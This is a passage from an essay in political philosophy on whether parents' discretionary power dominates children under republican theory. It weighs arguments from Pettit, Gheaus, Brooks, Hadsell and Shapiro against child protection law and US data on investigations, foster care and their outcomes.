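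The parents' power to choose the girl's school is partly arbitrary on the rules test. Compulsory schooling, and a required curriculum where there is one, limit what a religious school can leave out, but no rule guides the parents' choice among the schools that are allowed. On the interest test, the result depends on which schools are available. Macleod, whom Peterson (2018) quotes, writes that education "plays a crucial role in securing some general conditions of non-domination", so a poor choice can do lasting damage. A school that teaches well and leaves the girl able to question its faith may serve both kinds of interest, but one that teaches gay pupils to be ashamed of themselves does not. If her parents are free to choose either, their power to choose the second is arbitrary even if they pick the first. The verdict is disputed because Clayton would also object to the good religious school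 if her parents chose it in order to enrol her in their religion.

The girl's parents can end her contact with her grandmother without giving a reason to a court or anyone else, so no rule binds them. The girl has an interest in keeping a long and loving relationship, and also in having somebody who can end it if, for example, her grandmother drives her while drunk. A power to end contact only for the girl's sake would therefore pass the interest test. Her parents' power is wider, since they could also use it to punish the grandmother for a remark about their marriage. They may sincerely call the grandmother a bad influence, but Gheaus points out that society trusts most of the adults whom parents exclude to bring up children of their own, and this grandmother has already brought up one of the parents.

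### Serving a ward and having to serve one

The last column of the table describes the power parents have, not how they use it. Most parents who are free to refuse vaccines have their children vaccinated, but their power to refuse is still arbitrary.

Suppose two brothers in different countries each become guardian to an orphaned niece and manage her inheritance. Each spends the money only on his niece and keeps honest accounts. One files his accounts every year with a court that can replace him, while the other lives where no such court exists. The nieces are equally well off, but only the first brother's niece has a guardian who *must* serve her interests. The other niece is in the position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes, where your welfare depends on what others decide and you have no recourse against them.

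One can lose this distinction even while stating the theory. Gheaus attributes to Pettit a definition on which one person dominates another if they wield power in a way that fails to track the other's well-being. Read literally, this implies that the second brother does not dominate, because his use of power never fails to track the other's well-being. Gheaus's own argument concerns what parents *could* do with impunity, which is the better version to use.

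A harder question is whether love counts as a constraint. Most parents would find it almost impossible to starve their child, so it may seem pedantic to say that nothing forces them to feed her. Arnold and Harris doubt Pettit's example of control, in which a neighbour gives back the key to your liquor cabinet because he values your relationship. They object that your control would vanish if he became indifferent. Love is much stronger than neighbourliness, but it too protects the child only while her parent feels it, and she needs protection most when the parent does not.

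A practical test is to imagine a change in the guardian and see whether the ward would still be safe. The second brother might remarry, and his new wife might resent the girl. If only his honesty then protects her inheritance, he serves her interests but does not have to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the republican remedy is to make the master less of a master, which improving his character does not do.

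### Who says what the interests are

People disagree about what is good for children. If a guardian's power must track the ward's interests, somebody has to decide what those interests are, and that person seems to gain a great deal of power over families.

But the disagreement is narrower than it looks because, as Brooks argues, a child's best interests leave room for more than one diet or faith. A judge need not choose between them and only has to set limits, for instance by ruling out malnutrition and illiteracy. People agree much more about these limits.

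Republicans also have ways to exclude a guardian's private theory of what is good for the ward. Pettit requires parents to go by "non-idiosyncratic lights". Another way is to count only *common avowable interests*, roughly the interests that people share and could openly acknowledge. A father who privately believes that hunger builds character could hardly present going hungry as an interest that children share. Dumitru (2018), in *Freedom as non-domination, education and the common avowable interests of pupils*, uses the idea of common avowable interests to propose reforms to Romanian schools.

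Shared standards can be wrong. Within living memory, teachers in many countries made left-handed children write with their right hands, and many respectable people thought this was good for the children. Such a standard protects a child from an eccentric parent but exposes her to the majority's mistakes, so nobody's view of her interests should be final. A parent whose view is final is in the same position as the kind master, even if the parent is sincere. Which institution should judge the child's interests is a question of enforcement.

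A related complaint is that the interest test makes the republican idea of freedom too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if arbitrary power just meant unjust or illegitimate power, republican freedom would become a general account of the human good. The interest test, properly stated, avoids this because it concerns the constraints on a power. A thriving child may therefore be dominated if her parents answer to nobody, and a very sick child is hardly dominated when her devoted parents answer to doctors and a court.

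But the complaint is right that two people who disagree about whether something is good for a child may also disagree about whether the parent who can impose it dominates her. Pettit wants domination to be a matter of fact that people with different values can agree on, and under the interest test they sometimes won't agree.

### Paternalism towards adults

If being forced to serve people's interests is enough to keep power from being arbitrary, a government forced to serve its citizens' health could ban alcohol without dominating anyone. This looks like the wrong result. Isaiah Berlin raised a similar worry about theories that equate freedom with self-mastery. He accepted that being coerced for my own good may sometimes benefit me, but he rejected the claim that this is not coercion if my true self wants it.

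Arnold and Harris accept some of this. They consider someone who could live under the laws of their own country, where they have a say, or move to Sweden, where we are to suppose that the laws track their interests but they would have no say. According to Arnold and Harris, the newcomer in Sweden does not depend on the lawmakers' generosity, because laws that effectively protect their interests will forbid officials to interfere arbitrarily. Following the political theorist Patchen Markell, they add that losing control is often a different wrong from domination, called *usurpation*. On this view, the drinker under the ban may well have a complaint of usurpation rather than domination, because others have taken over a decision that was his.

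Gheaus's answer is simpler. She recommends the interest test for people who cannot authoritatively accept or refuse others' power over them, including children and adults whose mental illness has compromised their autonomy. A competent adult has a respect interest in deciding nearly everything in his own life, so his interests as a whole could rarely justify a power to overrule him for his own good. He also has an interest in controlling those who govern him. The interest test thus permits a good deal of paternalism towards a four-year-old and less towards a fifteen-year-old, and for a competent adult it requires much the same as the control test.

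People who are classed with children lose the claim to control what happens to them and keep only the claim that it be for their good. This makes it dangerous to class people wrongly, which is easily done. Immediately after excepting children from his doctrine of liberty, Mill also excepted whole peoples whom he judged to be in their "nonage". He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern them if it aimed at their improvement. A colonial governor could have accepted the interest test on those terms, since he would also have judged what counted as improvement. Someone who denies that she belongs in the class therefore needs a way to contest her classification that does not depend on her guardian's agreement.

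## Whether publicly set limits make parental discretion legitimate

For a ward's protection not to depend on her guardian's agreement, someone outside the relationship has to decide what guardians may do. In a modern society the obvious candidate is the political community, acting through its laws and courts. Many people would say it already does this. Parents have a great deal of power, but the public has set limits on it, and officials step in when a parent exceeds them. If that is enough, parents who stay within the limits do not dominate their children.

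### A culture of children's rights

In a 1996 remark about parents, Pettit names two safeguards, a culture of children's rights and guards against abuse. Without them, he says, parents will have subjugating power "individually or jointly". Since parents can hold this power jointly, having two parents is not a safeguard in itself. A mother may restrain a father, but if they agree that their son will not see a doctor, nobody in the house can overrule them.

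The guards are laws and the people who enforce them. Pettit also wants a culture, and his 2026 paper helps to explain why. He holds that the law has to define people's basic liberties but does not have to defend every one of them, because social norms can defend some of them. The prospect of being slighted or shunned may be enough to keep richer or stronger people from using some of their powers. Norms can also influence conduct that no inspector sees. A mother who mocks her son's stammer will never face a court, but she may stop because her sister is visibly appalled.

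Norms protect a child only if they are strong and somebody is there to apply them. In 1996 Pettit described a husband who can beat his wife and expect at most mild disapproval from the neighbours. He said the husband has a high degree of arbitrary power, even in a society otherwise governed by law, and he said the same of a teacher who can punish pupils on flimsy pretexts. Mild disapproval would protect a child no better, and there may not even be any disapproval where people think that how others raise their children is none of their business.

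Gheaus reads Pettit as assuming that existing rights and child-protection policies may be enough if the authorities implement them properly. Pettit's sentence does suggest this, but strictly he describes only what happens when the safeguards are missing. A further argument is needed to show that parents stop dominating their children once the safeguards are in place.

### Why private agreement is not enough

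Private people have no authority to set limits for each other, which is one reason to look to the state. Hadsell (2026) argues in *Why (and How) States Protect Children* that parents dominate their children wherever no state makes and enforces family law, even if the parents are perfectly virtuous. His argument is Kantian, and he uses "domination" for any violation of a person's right to independence, which is broader than Pettit's usage.

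His main example is about Alex, who is raising his nine-year-old daughter Emily in a place with no state. Emily has a right to an education. But Alex is too busy hunting and farming to teach her, and he distrusts the local teaching co-ops, so she gets none. A teacher called John wants to enrol her in his co-op.

Hadsell thinks that neither man can settle the matter rightfully. Alex cannot oblige John to stay out merely by declaring himself in charge of Emily, and John cannot oblige Alex to give way merely by disagreeing. Emily's right does not specify whether she should learn farming or science, and neither man has the standing to decide this for the other. Neither can be sure that others will respect his claims if he respects theirs. Even if the two men agreed, Emily's schooling would depend on their private choice, and either could change his mind. A state removes these defects because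 its legislature determines what parents owe their children, its courts apply the law to particular families, and its officials enforce it against everyone.

There is an exception for clear cases. John may stop Alex from murdering Emily, since nobody could reasonably dispute that she has a right to her life. But suppose John takes several neglected children away from a bad father and raises them well. Hadsell holds that John may have acted virtuously but has still wronged the father and now dominates the children, because he has made himself their legislator, judge and enforcer. A republican of Pettit's kind can agree that John dominates the children, for the simpler reason that nobody is checking him either.

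Hadsell also argues that the state is responsible for parental power. Parents have legal authority over a child because the state recognises them as her parents, usually at birth and without asking whether they are fit. If that is right, a state that narrows parents' legal powers is changing powers it granted, so parents cannot simply object that it is intruding on a private arrangement.

This is a good argument that the limits must be public. Hadsell then concludes that children who live under a properly constituted state no longer stand in a slave-like relationship to their parents, but that conclusion also depends on the content of the law. A statute that makes girls leave school at ten is public, precise and enforceable. He could answer that it violates the girls' rights, but he would then concede that public authority alone does not make the limits good ones.

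### Officers, judges and parents

Brooks offers the fullest republican defence of public limits. He holds that parents exercise authority rather than domination if they keep within rules that citizens control through public reasoning. Such rules may leave room for choice, so that parents can decide how to feed a child but cannot starve the child.

Brooks mainly compares parents to police officers. Officers decide whether to search someone, arrest a suspect or recommend a charge, and two conscientious officers may decide differently in similar circumstances. Brooks thinks this makes nobody unfree as long as both follow rules that citizens control. If citizens dislike the variation, they can tighten the rules, but until they do, the officers are not dominating anyone. He says the same of a judge who chooses between prison and a community sentence, and cites Pettit's view that the best sort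 of law can leave officials a good deal of discretion. By the same reasoning, a couple who raise their son as a vegetarian are using discretion that the public has left to them.

Two families can bring up their children very differently without either being tyrannical, and a parent does not have to justify every routine decision. If all discretion were illegitimate, judges' discretion would be illegitimate too.

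But police officers may act only in certain circumstances, such as when they have a warrant or grounds for suspicion, whereas parents may generally do whatever the rules don't forbid. On Pettit's definition, people interfere at will when they do not have to wait for some independent circumstance that would entitle them to interfere. An officer has to wait for such a circumstance, but a father who forbids his daughter to see a friend does not, since she need not have done anything wrong. He is more like an officer who may order the people on her beat about as she pleases provided that she does not injure them, and republicans would hardly accept such an officer just because a parliament had authorized her.

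Small children need somebody to decide things for them all day, so the law cannot require a special ground for every meal and nap. That is a good reason to give parents the power, but it does not mean the power is constrained in the way an officer's is.

People can also challenge what the police do to them. A man whom the police search unlawfully can hire a lawyer, make a complaint, talk to a newspaper and vote for a candidate who promises reform. A four-year-old whose parents mistreat her can do none of this, and she may not know that anything is wrong, because she has no other family to compare with her own. Brooks discusses Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's claim that liberals prefer exit as a cure for domination, as when a worker leaves a bad employer, while republicans prefer voice. A small child has hardly any voice, and Brooks concedes that children cannot leave their families by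 their own efforts.

Hospital rules can protect a patient in a coma, who cannot complain about his doctor, because nurses and relatives see what happens and can complain for him. So a child's inability to complain does not defeat Brooks's argument. But parents largely choose which adults spend time with their child, whereas a doctor does not choose which relatives visit a patient. The comparison with the police therefore holds only to the extent that someone the parents did not choose regularly sees the child and can act on what they see.

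### Limits that only adults write

Children have no part in the public reasoning that sets the limits on parents. Brooks replies that few of us took part in the decisions to outlaw murder, theft or tax evasion either, and that these laws do not dominate us, because the citizenry in general controls them. A harder objection is that the public reasoning excludes children as a whole class. Brooks answers that the exclusion is temporary and that the limits bind parents whether or not children helped to make them.

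Brooks's choice of laws makes this look easier than it is. An adult voting on theft law may later be a victim of theft or be wrongly accused of it, so she has reason to want a law that is fair to both. An adult voting on the powers of parents may become a parent but will never again be a child, so she may suffer if the limits are too strict, but others will suffer if they are too loose. Adults remember childhood and most care about children, but republicans do not usually rely on the stronger party's affection to protect the weaker.

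Cohen observes that children's interests differ from those of their parents and other adults, and that these interests get no formal representation. This may be one reason most countries still let parents smack a child, although the same blow to another adult would be an assault. Some adults sincerely believe that smacking is good for children, but they might have had to defend that belief more carefully if children could vote.

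Rome is a harder case for Brooks. He reports from the *Digest*, a compilation of Roman law, that a father kept his power even if he went insane and that nobody could resign it. So public law, rather than individual fathers, set the terms of this power. Adult sons could vote and hold office while still in their father's power, and those who had children and outlived their fathers acquired the same power in turn. Republicans still regard the sons' subjection as a model of domination, even though it was temporary and followed public rules.

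Brooks could answer that Rome shut women and slaves out of public life, so the people as a whole never controlled its law. This distinguishes Rome from a modern democracy, but it does not help the children much, because the women who have since joined the lawmakers are also adults, and many are mothers with parental powers of their own.

Simpson (2017) raises a more general form of this worry against Pettit. He argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any one citizen, so everybody is under the power of either the government or the people. Pettit's 1996 article contains a partial answer. People who could interfere with you only if they organised themselves into a single agent have a merely virtual capacity to interfere, which he does not count as actual domination. This may reassure an adult, whose fellow citizens are a loose crowd with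 shifting majorities, but it gives a child less reassurance, because adults have already organised themselves into a legislature and children are excluded from it whichever majority holds power.

The word "rights" in Pettit's phrase could help. If courts enforce a child's rights against the legislature as well as against parents, they also constrain the adults who write the limits. It also helps if someone has the job of speaking for children. Norway created a public ombudsman for children in 1981, and many countries have followed. An ombudsman is also an adult, but parents cannot dismiss an ombudsman for disagreeing with them.

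Brooks himself mentions a requirement that parents support the child's best interests. If limits are legitimate because they meet that requirement, then public reasoning is a way of finding and enforcing good limits, and adults can get those limits wrong no matter how freely they argue.

### What parents can still do inside the limits

Suppose that the limits are reasonable and officials enforce them. A restless father moves to a new town every year and takes his daughter with him. By twelve she has been to six schools and lost touch with every friend she made. He has always enrolled her in school and has never neglected her. If he were separated from her mother and the mother objected, a court might hear the case, but it is much less likely to hear one based on the girl's objection alone.

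On Brooks's account, this father does not dominate his daughter, because he is within the publicly set limits. Gheaus thinks he does, and would think so even if he had never moved house, because she objects to what parents *could* do with impunity, such as uprooting children from their communities.

The police comparison supports her. An officer who dislikes a man might find some lawful ground to stop him every morning. Each stop may satisfy the rules, but many legal systems would still treat this as an abuse, because the officer is using police powers for a purpose they were not given for. A good account of discretion therefore needs to cover purposes as well as boundaries.

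A fiduciary is someone who has to act for another person's benefit, such as a trustee. On the fiduciary model of parenthood, which *Special Agents* discusses, a parent's discretion comes entirely from the duties she has undertaken, and it ends if she stops fulfilling them. A trustee may choose among many sound investments, but she may not pick one to help her brother's business. Likewise, a father could choose where to live, but he could not disregard his daughter's schooling and friendships.

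A parent is much harder to hold to this standard than a trustee. Trustees keep accounts that a court can inspect, whereas a father's reasons for moving are mostly known only to him. Having officials examine them every time would damage the family closeness that Gheaus thinks children need.

Brooks could reply that the public should tighten the limits. He describes republican limits on parents as "demanding", a word he takes from Gheaus. But Gheaus is describing reforms she wants, which could include denying parents the right to impose medical and educational decisions that fail to serve the child. The limits Brooks names are the familiar bans on starving and neglecting children. His conclusion may hold for parents living under Gheaus's reforms, but it leaves open whether parents under present laws dominate their children.

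Parents would keep some discretion even under Gheaus's reforms. They make many decisions on the spur of the moment, with no time to weigh reasons, and she accepts that some of these will favour the parent. Pettit's 2026 paper gives a reason not to worry about some of them. He asks for *adequate* security, not complete insulation from other people's power, and he thinks people may need no protection against interference that imposes only trivial penalties.

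This suggests asking what is the worst a guardian could do without breaking the rules. If the rules on bedtimes forbid outright neglect, the worst that remains is a few boring evenings, and a child can be secure enough without further protection. If the rules let a guardian change a child's school every year or refuse a useful treatment, the worst is serious, even though the public set the rules. The test's one weakness is that trivial penalties add up. A mother who overrules her son on every minor matter for ten years never does anything that would be easy to define in a statute, yet he grows up without the small domain of his own that Braithwaite and Pettit recommended.

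### Relying on parents' virtue

No rule can govern everything that happens in a home. According to Gheaus, John Ferejohn accepts in "Pettit's Republic" (2001) that laws and institutions can restrain parents only so far without undermining family intimacy, and he suggests that we rely on parental virtue instead.

Gheaus calls this overly optimistic. She points to the evidence on child abuse, neglect and runaway children, which suggests that virtue often fails. She adds that republicans belong to a long tradition, in which she includes Montesquieu, of not relying on the morality of people who hold concentrated political power. Hadsell goes further and argues that Alex could be a perfect father and still have no authority to decide Emily's education by himself.

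Ferejohn is right that how parents treat a child from day to day depends more on their character than on the law. Even Gheaus's own proposals would leave some of a child's life to her parents' good will. This is a reason to help people become better parents. But if we conclude that good parents do not dominate, we are likely to look for bad parents and leave parental powers unchanged, although the law gives good and bad parents the same powers.

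### Dividing the charge between state and parents

The political theorist Ian Shapiro offers another way to draw the line in *Democratic Justice* (1999), a book that, according to The American Prospect's *Ian Shapiro's Democratic Justice* (2001), asks how to join democracy and justice. A family with a toddler in it cannot govern itself democratically. Shapiro's proposal is to divide the authority over her. The state has charge of her *basic interests*, which are roughly the security, nutrition, health and education that she needs to become a normal adult who can take part in a democracy. Her parents have charge of her *best interests*, meaning her good beyond that minimum. (In family courts "best interests" means something else, namely the standard that judges use when they make decisions about a child.)

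Shapiro improves on Brooks by specifying what the limits must protect. Brooks leaves their content to public reasoning, so a public that cared little about children's health could leave decisions about it to parents. Shapiro also gives the state a positive responsibility, and a state that only punishes parents after they have failed a child has not met that responsibility.

The division has plausible results for the seven-year-old whose parents can decide as they like about her bedtime, vaccinations, school and contact with her grandmother. Her parents decide her bedtime. Protection against a dangerous disease is part of her basic interest in health, so the state can overrule them if they refuse a recommended vaccine without a medical reason. The state decides what any school must teach her, and her parents choose among the schools that teach it.

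The grandmother's case is harder. A child can become a healthy, educated adult without knowing her grandmother, so on a narrow reading of basic interests the girl's parents could still end the relationship out of spite. Gheaus's objection therefore still applies to decisions that don't affect those interests. Shapiro could count close relationships as a basic interest, which would protect the girl better but would also give officials a say in whom families spend time with.

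A scheme that only divides authority between the state and parents tends to leave out decisions that belong to the child, and it leaves out more as she grows older. Neither the state nor her parents should decide whether a fifteen-year-old keeps a diary or believes in God. The scheme needs to reserve some decisions for the child, and more of them as she matures.

Somebody must also decide where basic interests end, and legislators, judges and social workers will hold that power. A state in charge of every child's basic interests is itself a guardian. If its officials wrongly take a girl from her home, she has as little control over them as she had over her parents.

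## How well child protection checks parents, and who checks the state

Most countries already give the state the power to check parents. Officials can question parents about a child, and a court can take the child away from them. Whether this makes parents' power safe depends on how often officials notice misuse and what happens to the child after they step in.

### What the law leaves to parents

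The most widely accepted rules are in the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which the General Assembly adopted in 1989 and every member state except the United States has ratified. Under Article 3, courts, officials and legislatures must treat the child's best interests as "a primary consideration" in all their actions concerning children. Article 19 requires states to protect children from violence, abuse and neglect by their parents or other carers. Under Article 9, officials may not separate a child from her parents against their will unless her best interests make it necessary, and a court must be able to review the decision. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them, and adults must give them weight according to her age and maturity.

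Article 5 requires states to respect parents' rights and duties to guide the child in using her own rights, "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". Sutherland (2020) notes that the earlier Declaration of the Rights of the Child had no such article. She adds that states owe this respect only to guidance that is appropriate and keeps pace with the child's capacities. This is close to the developing-agent defence, but people disagree about what is appropriate. The Committee on the Rights of the Child (2023), which monitors the Convention, issued a statement to clarify what parental guidance and evolving capacities mean. The Committee can criticise a government but cannot overrule it, so national law sets the limits that bind parents.

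In England, the main statute is the Children Act 1989. A court may put a child into the care of the local authority only if she is suffering, or is likely to suffer, "significant harm". The harm must also come from care that falls below what one could reasonably expect of a parent, or from her being beyond her parents' control. The judge considers what would be best for her only after finding this, and her welfare is then paramount. A child's best interests alone therefore cannot justify taking her into care. A girl who would plainly do better with her music teacher's family stays with her parents if the harm test is not met. Mr Justice Hedley said in 2007 that society must be willing to tolerate parenting that is "eccentric" or "barely adequate".

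American parents also have constitutional protection. The Supreme Court has held since the 1920s that they have a right to direct their children's upbringing, and in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) it required clear and convincing evidence before a state may end their legal relationship with a child. Each state writes its own definition of abuse, but Congress sets a minimum. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), a federal report, gives that minimum as a parent's or caretaker's act or failure to act that results in death, serious harm, sexual abuse or exploitation, or that creates "an imminent risk of serious harm".

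These thresholds leave the seven-year-old girl's parents most of the powers described in her case. They could choose her bedtime and a religious school in either country. English law would not make them vaccinate her. American states require vaccines for school, but many let parents opt out for religious or personal reasons. Her grandmother would have a better chance of contact in England, where she could ask a court for permission to apply for it. In the American case *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), a mother had limited her daughters' visits with their dead father's parents, and a judge had ordered more. The Supreme Court sided with the mother because the judge had given no special weight to her decision as a fit parent.

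The state also enforces parents' power. According to *Political Parenthood*, a legal study of why parents have authority, 26 American states require police to return a runaway to her guardian, although most runaways are escaping abuse or threats from a caregiver. Police in those states will therefore return a girl who runs away unless someone has already reported her parents.

### From a phone call to foster care

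The United States publishes unusually full figures on child protection. The newest edition of the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment*, published in January 2026, covers the year to 30 September 2024. The first three rates below come from Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post about that edition.

| Stage, year to September 2024 | Per 1,000 children |
|---|---|
| Calls alleging abuse or neglect | 59.3 |
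| Children whom an agency investigated or assessed | 40.6 |
| Children whom an agency confirmed as victims | 7.2 |
| Children who entered foster care | about 2.3 |

The last rate is the 172,600 entries to foster care that the Children's Bureau reports in *The AFCARS Dashboard*, divided by a child population of about 73.6 million. It is slightly too low, because Washington State had not yet sent usable data. The count of entries also includes some children who entered care for other reasons, such as their own behaviour.

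The first row counts calls, and one call often concerns several children in a household. In 2023, about 4.4 million calls covered about 7.8 million children, or roughly 106 per 1,000, with some children counted more than once.

Agency staff first decide whether a call is within their responsibilities, and in 2024 they accepted 47.1 percent of calls. Most accepted calls lead to an investigation, in which a caseworker decides whether abuse or neglect took place. Some lead to an "alternative response", in which the caseworker looks at what the family needs and makes no finding about abuse.

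Professionals such as teachers, police officers and doctors made 70.9 percent of the accepted reports in 2023, while friends, neighbours and relatives made 14.8 percent. Parents did not choose most of these professionals, a point missing from the comparison between parents and police officers. Calls to the hotlines fell sharply in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools. A likely reason is that fewer outsiders saw the children, though the figures alone are not enough to prove it.

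### Missed cases and unconfirmed ones

The rate of 7.2 victims per 1,000 children counts only those whom someone reported, whose report the agency accepted, and for whom a caseworker found enough evidence. Nobody reports some children, and caseworkers can lack evidence because adults lie or babies cannot talk. Children who receive an alternative response do not count as victims, even if someone did hurt them. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a report alone predicted later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a confirmed report. This suggests that many unconfirmed reports concern children who are at risk.

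Agencies' rules also affect the count. New Jersey confirmed 1.2 victims per 1,000 children in 2024 and Maine 15.4, and it is hard to believe that parents in Maine mistreat children at nearly thirteen times the rate. Texas recently narrowed its definition of neglect to cases of "blatant disregard" that cause harm or immediate danger. New York now requires a preponderance of the evidence, where "some credible evidence" used to be enough. Both states cite these changes in explaining why they confirmed fewer victims. Child Welfare Monitor, which makes this point about counting, opposes the current movement to reduce intervention in families, but the point holds whichever side one takes.

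The evidence for a long-term fall in maltreatment is stronger. Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, report that since 1993 the rate of confirmed sexual abuse has fallen by 70 percent, physical abuse by 63 percent and neglect by 31 percent. Reports to agencies rose overall, so a drop in reporting does not explain the fall. Records from medical examiners, which do not depend on a caseworker's judgement, also show fewer homicides of children under six. Finkelhor and colleagues say that researchers disagree about the cause. They cite one study linking falls in physical abuse to higher state spending on child welfare, and another linking falls in physical abuse and neglect to wider public health insurance. Both findings are correlations, so child protection may have contributed to the fall, but it is not known how much.

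Caseworkers also investigate many families without confirming any abuse. Of the children who received an investigation or alternative response in 2024, 15.8 percent were confirmed victims, 56.2 percent had reports that the caseworker could not substantiate, and 13.9 percent received an alternative response. Another 11.8 percent were not alleged to have been abused, and were probably included because some states look at every child in a household when somebody reports abuse of one.

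Much of this is unavoidable, because a teacher must report a suspicion, while a caseworker needs evidence to conclude that a parent abused a child. Suppose that one in six children with a certain kind of bruise got it from a parent. To protect that child, a teacher has to report all six, and caseworkers will visit five families in which no parent caused the bruise. If she waits until she is sure, she spares those families a visit but leaves the abused child at risk.

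Even a confirmed finding does not always lead to help. In 2024, agencies gave services after their response to 296,738 confirmed victims, only about 56 percent of the total, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from an American child welfare organisation. Parents were 76.3 percent of the people agencies found responsible for maltreatment, so many of the victims who received no such services presumably went on living with the parent who had mistreated them. The check on parents therefore misses children and often does little for those it finds.

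### Whether removal helps the child

Children who have been in foster care do worse on average than other children. But most of them had already suffered abuse or neglect, so the comparison does not separate the effect of foster care from the effect of that earlier harm.

Economists have found a way round this. In many places, the agency gives each new case to the next investigator on a rota, and some investigators remove children much more often than others. Luck may therefore give two similar children reported in the same week different chances of removal. Suppose strict investigators remove five children in a hundred and lenient ones remove three, and one fewer child in a hundred suffers further abuse in the strict group. The researchers attribute that difference to the two extra removals, which suggests that removal prevents further abuse for half of the children whom a strict investigator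 would remove and a lenient one would not.

This method measures the effect of foster care only on *marginal* children, those whom a strict investigator would remove and a lenient one would not, so its results don't apply to children whom every investigator would remove. It also assumes that strict investigators differ from lenient ones only in how often they remove children. If strict investigators also arrange more drug treatment for parents, the estimated effect of foster care will wrongly include any benefits of that treatment.

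Joseph Doyle used this design in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007), with school-aged children in Illinois. Marginal children, especially older ones, tended to do better if they stayed at home, with less delinquency, fewer teenage births and higher earnings. The estimated effects were so large that Doyle advised caution about their size. In a 2008 paper, he found that marginal children were two to three times as likely to enter the criminal justice system as adults if the state had placed them in foster care.

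Max Gross and Jason Baron reached the opposite result in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (2022), using the same design in Michigan. Foster care made marginal children less likely to be the subject of later allegations of abuse and raised their mathematics scores by about a third of a standard deviation. Most of the gains appeared after the children left care, when most were back with their parents. Gross and Baron take this as a sign that the parents had improved in the meantime. In another Michigan study, they found that placement reduced adult arrests and convictions.

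Doyle also measured adult crime, so the two sets of results do not differ only because the researchers measured different outcomes. The most plausible explanation is that foster care differed between the two states. Illinois had about 50,000 children in care at its peak in the late 1990s, and they often stayed for years. In Michigan, a typical stay was shorter and ended in a return home. The marginal children probably differed as well. A state that removes children readily will take some who are in little danger, and they have less to gain from removal than marginal children in a state that removes only the worst cases.

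Anthony Bald and colleagues (2022) studied children in Rhode Island whose cases began before they turned six. Removal from home raised girls' test scores and made them less likely to repeat a school year, but had no detectable effect on boys.

These studies do not support a general power to remove children whenever officials think it would help. In borderline cases, whether removal helps the child depends on the quality and length of the care that follows, so a state that cannot offer good care has less reason to remove her. Narrower powers may also be enough. Caseworkers recorded neglect as a circumstance in 55 percent of entries to foster care in the year to September 2025, physical abuse in 13 percent and inadequate housing in 10 percent. If bad housing is the main problem, the state can pay for a better flat and leave the child with her parents.

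Another problem is that the method works only because investigators treat similar families differently. Brooks thinks such differences are harmless among police officers who all keep to public rules, but here, whether a child goes on living with her mother may depend on which investigator was next on the rota.

### Investigation as a power over families

Few investigated children go into care, but an investigation is itself a serious interference. The investigator may look through the kitchen cupboards, question the children alone and ask to see their skin. American parents can usually legally refuse to let her in unless she has a warrant or there is an emergency, but many do not know this, and those who do may fear that refusing will count against them. Since 2023, Texas has required investigators to tell parents about their rights.

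Investigation is also very common. Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 37.4 percent of American children experience an investigation before they turn 18, including 53.0 percent of Black children and 28.2 percent of white children. They used records from 2003 to 2014 and assumed that the rate of first investigations at each age would stay the same. An annual rate of 40.6 per 1,000 would add up to 73 percent over eighteen years if no child were involved twice, so Kim's lower estimate implies that many children are involved in more than one investigation. The annual rate has fallen from 47.8 per 1,000 in 2018, so the lifetime figure for children born now may be lower than Kim's.

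Poverty and other hardships explain some of the gap between Black and white children, but probably not all of it. Baron, Doyle and colleagues studied more than 200,000 allegations in Michigan in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2024). Calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children who faced the same risk of future maltreatment at home. Most of this gap arose during investigations, and it was concentrated among children who were in danger, so part of the unfairness may be that officials left white children in dangerous homes.

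For *Investigating Families* (2023), the sociologist Kelley Fong followed investigations in Connecticut and interviewed mothers, caseworkers and the professionals who report families. She found that teachers and doctors often call because they hope the agency will help a family with housing or money. But caseworkers have little of either to give, and instead bring scrutiny and the threat of removal. Most cases close without a removal, yet mothers learn to be careful about what they say to the professionals who might help them, since telling a nurse that they feel overwhelmed could bring an investigator to the house.

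Republicans should recognise this as the guardedness of people under somebody's power. It fails the eyeball test, and it can also hurt children if their mothers avoid the doctor. But fear alone does not establish domination, because guilty people fear even a fair judge. On Pettit's conditions, whether investigators dominate parents depends on whether they can interfere at will and with impunity.

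An investigator usually has to wait for a report before she can start, but almost anyone can make one. If a hotline takes anonymous calls, a landlord or a former boyfriend can have an official inspect a woman's home whenever he likes, and he risks nothing by lying. The state thereby gives him a small arbitrary power over her. Texas and Arkansas have banned anonymous reports, and New York's governor has signed a similar ban. Referrals fell by about 6 percent in Texas in the following year and by 10 percent in Arkansas. Child Welfare Monitor objects that anonymous calls save lives. A hotline could instead take the caller's name and keep it from the parents, which would deter malicious callers and still protect a frightened neighbour.

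Impunity is the greater problem. A judge has to approve a lasting removal, but most investigations never reach a judge, and an investigator can get much of what she wants without one. She may tell a mother that the agency will go to court unless her son moves in with his aunt, and the mother may agree. The law professor Josh Gupta-Kagan calls such arrangements "hidden foster care" (2020). Officially the mother has volunteered, so she generally gets no hearing and no lawyer, and her son does not appear in the foster care statistics. Officials' power is much less arbitrary when they can use it only through a court than when they can use it by threatening to go to court.

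### Who guards the guardians

If parents need officials to check them, and officials can dominate families, then somebody has to check the officials. Whoever does so will also have power and need checking. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this puzzle when he asked "Who will guard the guards themselves?" in a joke about husbands who hire men to watch their wives.

If every guardian needs a superior, the puzzle has no solution, because the person at the top has none. Republicans answer that guardians can check each other. John Braithwaite, who wrote *Not Just Deserts* with Pettit, argued in *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust* (1998) that societies should arrange their guardians in a circle rather than a line. Nobody in a circle has the final say over everyone else, and several others can expose or stop anyone who misuses power. Some misuse may still occur, but the circle has to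 ensure that nobody can misuse power with impunity.

English care cases come fairly close to this. A social worker who wants to remove a child has to persuade a judge, though the police may hold a child in danger for up to 72 hours without a court order. The parents get a free lawyer whatever their income. The child has a lawyer and a children's guardian, who is independent of the local authority and reports on what would be best for her. A higher court can overturn the judge's decision, Parliament can change the law, and reporters may attend many hearings.

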